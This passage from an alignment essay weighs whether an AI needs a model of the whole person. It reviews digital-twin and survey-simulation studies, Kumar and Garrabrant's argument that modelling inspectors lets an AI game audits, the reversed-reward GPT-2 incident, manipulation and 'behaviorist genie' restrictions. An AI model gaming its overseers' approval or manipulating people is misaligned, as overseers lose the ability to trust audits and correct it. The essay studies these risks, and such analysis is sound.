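The point about deliberation weakens the premise that the AI must know how the person thinks about everything. To help with the house, the AI could remind the tea drinker of a letter in which the aunt promised the cousin a home. It would need to know that the letter is relevant, but not how much weight the tea drinker gives to promises.

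The AI would still need a reliable concept of a person being in control. It could also influence the decision by choosing which letters to mention, as in the earlier problem of manipulation. Christiano expects narrow value learning to make AI much easier to control, even when the AI is far more capable than people, but he says the relationship between the two isn't well understood.

### Simulating a thousand people

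The argument for a whole-person model also assumes that someone can build one. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) made a serious attempt in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI voice interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking for their life stories and their views on current issues. The participants also completed surveys and played economic games for real money. The researchers gave a language model what each participant had said and told it to answer further questions as that person would.

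The 2024 version reported that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure compares how often the simulations matched people's survey answers with how often people repeated their own answers two weeks later. Simulations given only demographic facts, such as age and sex, scored about 70% on this scale.

The researchers have since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. The table shows how often each method matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family. The researchers removed questions that overlapped substantively with the interview or with other questions in the survey.

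| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The commonest answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Dividing scores by people's own consistency raises them for every method. Picking the most common answer scores 75% on that scale, even though it uses no information about the individual. The best simulation closed about two-thirds of the gap between that method's score and the person's own consistency, which is a more informative comparison.

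The model found some answers in the interview and inferred others. For example, someone studying full time probably has no job, and therefore no supervisor at work. A random fifth of each interview gave 67.1% accuracy, and the rest added only 2.3 percentage points.

The extra information didn't help with the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed simulations missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice missed by 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21. The simulated players stayed too close to the choices that would earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people understand themselves without showing what they do when money or reputation is at stake. An AI managing someone's inheritance would need to know both.

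### Knowing the group and knowing the person

A model can predict a group's answers well with almost no information about its individual members. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) separates group prediction from knowledge of individuals by splitting each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. Suppose people rate how much they like tea from 0 to 100, and the average is 60. If a program predicts 60 for everyone, it is off by only 15 points for someone who answers 75, so it scores 85 out of 100 for that person on a common measure.

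If we shuffled a model's predictions among the participants, the average and the spread would stay the same, but each prediction would belong to the wrong person. An accurate average therefore doesn't show that a model can tell people apart. Most researchers haven't tested whether it can. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 studies in which researchers applied simulated answers. Only six compared the simulated answers with each participant's own answers across several questions, and none of those six compared its model with the average answer.

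Predicting groups may not require data on individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model, built without interviews or individual records, that predicts how groups of people answer surveys. For new questions from surveys it had seen in training, 4.5% of the predicted answers would have to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.6% if the national figure is used for every group.

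Predicting a particular person is much harder. A digital twin is a model built from one real person's answers and meant to answer new questions as that person would. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions on subjects such as personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then invited the same people to join 19 new studies and compared each person's answers with their twin's on 164 measures. In the table, accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, and correlation shows how well the twins' answers ranked people on each measure.

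| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full set of answers improved accuracy by 0.002 over the demographic facts, which could be due to chance. It helped more with ranking people. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both. A twin might predict 3 and 5, which is also off by one point each time but ranks them correctly. Even so, a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

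Peng and colleagues also found that the twins differed from people in consistent ways. The twins' answers varied too little, followed demographic stereotypes, and were less accurate for people with less education or income. The twins also reasoned better and were more favourable to technology than the people they represented. An AI that relied on such a twin might treat someone's mistakes as deliberate choices, since the twin wouldn't have made them.

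Ahn and colleagues then asked whether the part that models miss could be predicted. In one dataset, people had answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart, which separates lasting differences between people from noise. About 61% of the variation in people's deviations lasted. Only 6 of those 61 points came from a general tendency to answer higher or lower than others. The other 55 were specific to the question, as with someone who likes jazz more than most people do but likes coriander less.

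The language model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while the person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. For predicting whether someone likes tea, then, an old answer about tea may be much more useful than a long description of their personality. This favours asking the person about the specific matter over building a general description of them.

Related information can help too. The language model recovered about a quarter of the lasting question-specific differences on questions about which policies people supported, but less than 1% on most other questions. This may partly explain why Park and colleagues got better results, since their survey mostly covered correlated attitudes and their simulations could use other answers from the same survey. Their model was also newer. In their test, the best-informed simulation matched the person's answers 73%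 of the time and those of a simulation given no information about the person 64% of the time, so it had learned something about the individual.

Better models alone may not close the gap. Peng and colleagues tried several, including Gemini 3 Pro, and all performed modestly. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models and richer information improved some measures but didn't reliably reduce the number of people researchers needed to survey. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that when asked to infer someone's personality, most models stayed close to what is typical of people in general, though GPT-4 was a partial exception.

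Further training has had mixed results. Ahn and colleagues found that two models recovered less of the question-specific differences after training on people's answers. Park and colleagues trained an open model on other participants' answers to the questions it had to predict, and its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%. This method requires many people to have already answered the same question, which is realistic for a national survey but not for a question about the aunt's house.

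### Models trained on psychology experiments

Researchers can also train a model on what people do in experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of the language model Llama trained on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models in all but one experiment. Its average score is equivalent to giving each choice people made a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It also predicted behaviour in kinds of task it was not trained on.

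Centaur is a model of people in general. In these tests, its input included the participant's earlier choices in the experiment, so it could adapt to them a little. When it simulated whole sessions of a learning task, it produced the same mixture of learning styles as real participants. This requires information about how people vary, but not about which style a particular person has. Peng and colleagues also built digital twins on Centaur, and these did worse than twins built on GPT-4.1, perhaps because Centaur is based on a weaker language model.

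Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, used a larger collection with more than 200,000 participants. They told language models facts about each participant, such as age, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results. These facts hardly changed how well the models predicted that person's choices, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. They made no real difference even in experiments on child development, where age matters.

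They also found that the training that turns a language model into a useful assistant makes it worse at predicting people, and that this loss has grown in recent generations of the Qwen models. This is probably because the training rewards correct answers, while people often give wrong ones. The loss isn't inevitable, since Centaur's extra training improved its predictions on new tasks.

Centaur's creators hope it will contribute to a unified theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether a model that reproduces people's behaviour must share the mechanisms behind it. The same doubt applies to an AI that acts for someone, because even perfect predictions of behaviour don't show which actions reflect what the person wants and which are mistakes.

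These studies compare predictions with people's ordinary answers and choices. None tests whether a model can predict what someone would endorse on reflection, which the case for a whole-person model requires. Park and colleagues' participants changed about a fifth of their answers within two weeks, and the data don't show whether they had reconsidered or answered carelessly. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) adds that no set of data fully captures a person, including the data behind a digital twin.

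### The case for modelling people less

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant argue that models of people bring dangers that greater accuracy might not remove. Their example is again the AI that designs a city's transit system. We first test it on data from invented cities. The designs look reasonable and come with good arguments, and we have to decide whether to trust the AI with the real city.

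If the AI has no model of people, a design that looks good to us is fairly strong evidence that it is good. Suppose half of all the designs it might produce are good, and inspectors approve 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones. An approved design is then good with probability

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90.

An AI that models the inspectors can also work out what they will approve. If this raises the approval rate for bad designs to 80%, the probability falls to

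(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53.

The inspectors are as careful as before, but their approval is now almost no evidence that a design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant say that the audit has become less independent, and compare the situation to that of a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject. An AI with no model of people could still mislead inspectors in a weaker way. If developers keep rejecting designs they dislike and adjusting the AI, they may eventually select a version whose flaws they can't see.

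Ordinary programming errors are also more dangerous in an AI that knows what people value. If a mistake reverses the sign of its goal, an AI meant to satisfy people will look for what they hate, whereas one meant to solve puzzles will just solve them badly. Something like this happened on a small scale when OpenAI was training a version of its early language model GPT-2 on human ratings. A change to the code reversed the reward. It also reversed the penalty that held the model close to its earlier version, and the text stayed fluent. OpenAI had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only after it had finished.

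Accurate knowledge of people would also help a faulty AI manipulate them by letting it predict what they would overlook and how they would react. And an AI that cares about its principal's wishes gives other people something to threaten. If a dishonest buyer knew that the AI would do anything to protect the cousin, the buyer could threaten the cousin to get the house cheaply.

A very detailed simulation might have to contain something like regret to predict whether the tea drinker would regret evicting the cousin. If the simulation shared whatever makes people's suffering matter morally, running it could be wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such simulated beings "mind crime". Because people pursue goals, a program that predicts them well might also end up containing parts that pursue their own goals. Kumar and Garrabrant think modelling people makes such unexpected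 agents only slightly more likely.

### An AI barred from modelling minds

Yudkowsky has described a design that would avoid many of these problems. Arbital's entry *Behaviorist genie* defines it as an AI that can't model minds in more detail than an approved class of simple models allows. "Genie" means an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user, and "behaviorist" refers to psychologists who avoided discussing what happens in the mind. Such an AI could still be extremely good with physical objects and technology, so it could repair the aunt's roof, but it couldn't predict how the tea drinker would feel about the cousin.

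Designers could let the AI notice when a problem is turning into one about minds, and then restrict it to the approved models. Or they could build an AI from algorithms they fully understand, give it little ability to model people, and prevent it from improving itself.

Either way, the restriction would be hard to enforce. The designers might need a test that never lets through a computation that is a person, but lets through enough useful computations for the AI to work. They might also need to detect every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model things that humans partly affect, such as the price of a house or the number of passengers on a tram. If people had to approve each new subject and the AI raised one every second, they couldn't keep up.

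The entry also concedes that the restriction would block several obvious ways an AI could work out what its users mean. In his comments on the entry, Christiano calls the loss of usefulness "massive" and thinks it would be shocking if people accepted that loss for the sake of safety. He also doubts that the restriction would make the problem much easier. He argues that if an AI is safe until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in some other way.

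### How much an AI needs to know to be useful

Rohin Shah, first author of the experiments on learning people's biases described earlier, argues more generally that an AI could behave in an enormous number of ways and people want only a few of them. Each bit of information about what they want halves the possibilities, and a general rule such as "avoid large side effects" supplies only a few bits. Shah expects the most useful AI systems to be those that gather the most bits and interpret them correctly, and such systems would understand people very well.

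This is a strong objection to building AI systems that know nothing about people, but it doesn't show that the systems need a model of the whole person. In the house-building game described earlier, picking one plan from 10⁴⁰⁰ takes more than 1,300 bits. The assistant could learn many of these by watching where the players placed blocks, without modelling any other part of their lives. If the players had given it the blueprint, it would have had all the bits and could have built the house with no model of the players. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that someone has to turn a task into a specification like the blueprint, and that it isn't obvious how to do so for complex tasks without modelling people.

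Shah also argues that avoiding models of people would mean giving up a useful kind of oversight. Engineers can catch problems before a bridge falls down by judging how an AI reasons as well as whether its bridges stand up, but their feedback then contains a lot of information about how people think. The AI would learn little about engineers if they judged only the bridges. An AI that works in sales has to learn about people anyway, so the kind of feedback would make little difference.

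Garrabrant has since put more weight on a reason that also concerns oversight. He thinks people may learn to tell whether an AI is thinking about physics or about humans, but doubts they will be able to tell whether it is thinking about humans to help them or to manipulate them. Banning all thoughts about humans would then be easier to enforce than banning only the manipulative ones.

Shah is more optimistic about telling these apart. He agrees that an AI somewhat more capable than people would find it harder to trick them if it knew little about them. But he expects this protection to fail against a much more capable AI. If that AI had goals of its own, it would have a reason to learn about people and could do so quickly, and nobody would have trained it to help them.

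### Which dangers grow with detail

Some of these dangers arise as soon as an AI has any model of a person, while others require a very detailed one. Kumar and Garrabrant say that simulated minds and unexpected agents depend more on the model being human-like. The rest of the table is an inference from their examples and the cases above.

| Danger | With a crude model | With a detailed model |
|---|---|---|
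| Less independent audits | Begins once the AI models what inspectors approve | Bad designs become harder to spot |
| Bugs that reverse a goal | Serious even with simple ratings, as at OpenAI | The AI can harm more of what the person values |
| Threats from outsiders | Possible if the AI protects one thing the person values | Outsiders have more to threaten |
| Manipulation | Possible if the AI knows which wording people tend to accept | Much greater, since the AI can predict reactions to new arguments |
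| Simulated minds that matter morally | Very unlikely | Possible |
| Unexpected agents | Very unlikely | Somewhat more likely |

A long list of a person's values increases the harm an AI could do if its goal were reversed, but knowing how the person makes decisions would help it more with manipulation. A model of the whole person would contain both kinds of information.

Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should model people very well or not at all, depending on whether modelling them is a good idea. The table gives some support to a middle course, in which the model covers only the task. Such a model is very unlikely to contain a simulated mind, and it gives the AI less to use for manipulation. Its main remaining problem is the audit, but some tasks allow checks that don't depend on anyone's approval. For example, the city could run a trial line and time the journeys.

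The decision to sell the aunt's house can't be checked this way. The only test of whether the AI was right to sell it is what the tea drinker thinks on reflection, which is what a whole-person model is designed to predict. An AI with a good enough model could find the arguments most likely to make them approve of whatever it had done. So the person's approval is the weakest evidence of a good decision in the cases where an AI has the most reason to model the whole person.
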